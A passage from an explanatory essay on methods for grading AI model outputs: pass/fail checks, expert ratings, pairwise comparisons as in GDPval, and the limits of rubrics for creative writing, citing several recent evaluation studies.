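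Sampling is the other difficulty. Zhou and colleagues graded one reply per case and acknowledge that this can miss occasional unsafe replies. If a model does something forbidden in 1% of its outputs, an evaluator who grades 300 of them still has about a 5% chance of missing it entirely. The sample has to be large enough to detect the behaviour at the rate that matters, and it should concentrate on prompts likely to provoke it.

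### Joining checks with an expert's rating

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) combines narrow checks with a broader judgment to grade three research agents on 70 consulting tasks. Each task has about 15 pass/fail checks for specific figures, sources and formats. A former consultant also rates the output from 0 to 3 on five qualities: accurate data, sound reasoning, relevance, correct execution and usable format. An output is acceptable if it passes at least 80% of the checks, averages at least 2.5 on the ratings and receives no zeros.

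The share of checks passed and the average rating had a rank correlation of 0.80 over all 210 outputs, and of 0.75 to 0.77 within each agent's outputs. But only 29 of the 59 outputs that passed 80% of the checks were acceptable overall. Another 13 had no rating below 2 ("adequate") and missed only the required average, so that high threshold explains part of the gap. The remaining 17 had at least one rating below 2 and would have been accepted if graded by the checks alone.

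The correlation of 0.80 probably overstates how well the two methods agree independently, because the same expert supplied both the verdicts and the ratings. A reviewer then looked for mismatches between them, such as a low rating for execution alongside a high pass rate on the numerical checks. Each output received only one full grading, so there is no kappa to measure agreement between graders.

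One of the tasks also shows how a precise check can reject a correct answer. A company has to choose between a fixed shipping contract for $9.9 million and market rates plus fuel. A policy file contains a placeholder fuel price of $400 a ton, and the agent is supposed to look up the current price instead. The check requires the agent to recommend the fixed contract, which is cheaper only if fuel costs more than about $611 a ton. But the paper gives the current price as roughly $600 to $650. At $605, the market option costs $9.85 million, so an agent that correctly recommended it would fail. Specifying the date of the fuel price would have prevented this.

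### Comparing whole outputs

An evaluator can also skip the criteria and ask experts which of two outputs is better. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) used this method for 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by a human expert. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work judged as good as the human's or better.

Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, almost the same rate as the experts who compared research reports. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to make the comparisons, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The researchers still recommend human graders, but human grading is slow. Each comparison took more than an hour, and nine comparisons per task come to 1,980 for each model, or around 2,000 hours if the experts made each comparison separately.

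According to Asthana and colleagues, the people who wrote the GDPval tasks also prepared rubrics to guide the experts' comparisons. A later study, *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), gave the rubrics to model graders, and three of them agreed with each other 72% to 77% of the time. It's not clear whether the rubrics helped, because the study didn't test the graders without them.

The method suits a buyer choosing between two systems, but it leaves a developer with three problems:

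- **A win is not a pass.** The better of two outputs may still be unusable, and the loser may be perfectly good. A win rate of 47.6% doesn't say how many outputs a client could accept.
- **The result doesn't include a reason.** To find out why models lost, Patwardhan and colleagues had to group the experts' written explanations, and left some unlabelled because the reason was unclear.
- **Experts may recognise the model.** OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name.

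The written explanations showed that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Prompting it to check its files removed the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, and the full prompt, which included other fixes, raised its win rate by 5 points. Collecting reasons along with choices is therefore very useful in such comparisons.

Teachers face a similar trade-off. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes a single overall grade as faster to give but less informative than separate grades for each criterion. For work as long as GDPval's, a single grade may not even be faster.

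### Creative writing

The case against checklists is strongest for fiction. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, argue that a rubric fixes its list of qualities in advance, while a good story may succeed in a way nobody expected. They also argue that the qualities depend on each other. A flat tone might suit a numb narrator and ruin a farce, but a rubric that adds up separate scores gives it the same points in both. They had tried to break creative judgment into a detailed tree of sub-items but abandoned the attempt as a failure.

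That failure is an anecdote, and their experiment doesn't compare rubrics with overall judgments. The argument about dependence is stronger against adding up separate scores than against using criteria, because a criterion can require that the tone suit the narrator.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected real choices, such as upvotes, prizes and acceptances, in seven fields and compared how well models could predict them from scores on stated criteria versus from the text itself. The criteria captured at least 85% of the shared preference in code, mathematics, law and journalism, but only 61% to 85% in creative writing, humour and peer review.

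The gap remained even when a trained model combined the criteria instead of simply adding them up, and even after Spangher and colleagues allowed for useful criteria that their search might have missed. A rubric that one person writes in an afternoon would probably capture less. But upvotes and book deals measure what people reward, which is not always quality. The gap was largest for votes by the general community and smallest for choices by editors and judges.

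Defenders of rubrics reply that overall scores have worse problems. In their survey, Chen and colleagues argue that a single score doesn't show the reasons behind it, is easily influenced by things unrelated to quality, and doesn't help anyone improve the work. Even *QUIET* (2026), which proposes a different test for creative ability, accepts that rubrics scale well for highly standardised tasks. These are good reasons to use criteria, but they don't show that the criteria capture everything readers value.

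For creative work, it therefore seems best to collect both kinds of judgment. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) had annotators give each text an overall score and judge it on general criteria, such as whether it follows the prompt and whether a story's pacing works. A text should pass or fail only on whether it follows the brief. If the user asked for a 500-word story, a 2,000-word one fails however good it is. Several readers should annotate the other qualities descriptively. If a story meets every criterion and most readers still dislike it, their reasons may suggest a missing criterion.
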